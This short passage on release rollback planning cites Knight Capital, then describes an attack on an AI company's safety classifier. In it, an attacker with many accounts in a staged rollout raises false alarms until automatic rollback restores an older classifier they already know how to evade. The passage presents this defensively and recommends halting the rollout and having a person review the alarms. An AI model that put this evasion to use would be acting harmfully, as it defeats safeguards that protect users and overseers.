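People contribute more by planning a rollback in advance than by confirming it once a release is causing measurable harm. Knight Capital needed someone to determine beforehand whether the old version was safe to restore and, if it wasn't, to instruct staff to disconnect the system. Software or any one on-call employee could then have carried out the response.

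Automatic rollback is riskier when there is an adversary. Suppose an AI company releases a stricter classifier to a small group, and software will restore the old one if false alarms rise too far. An attacker with enough accounts in that group could cause false alarms to bring back a classifier they already know how to evade. The software should instead stop the release from spreading, and a person should check where the false alarms came from before restoring the old classifier.
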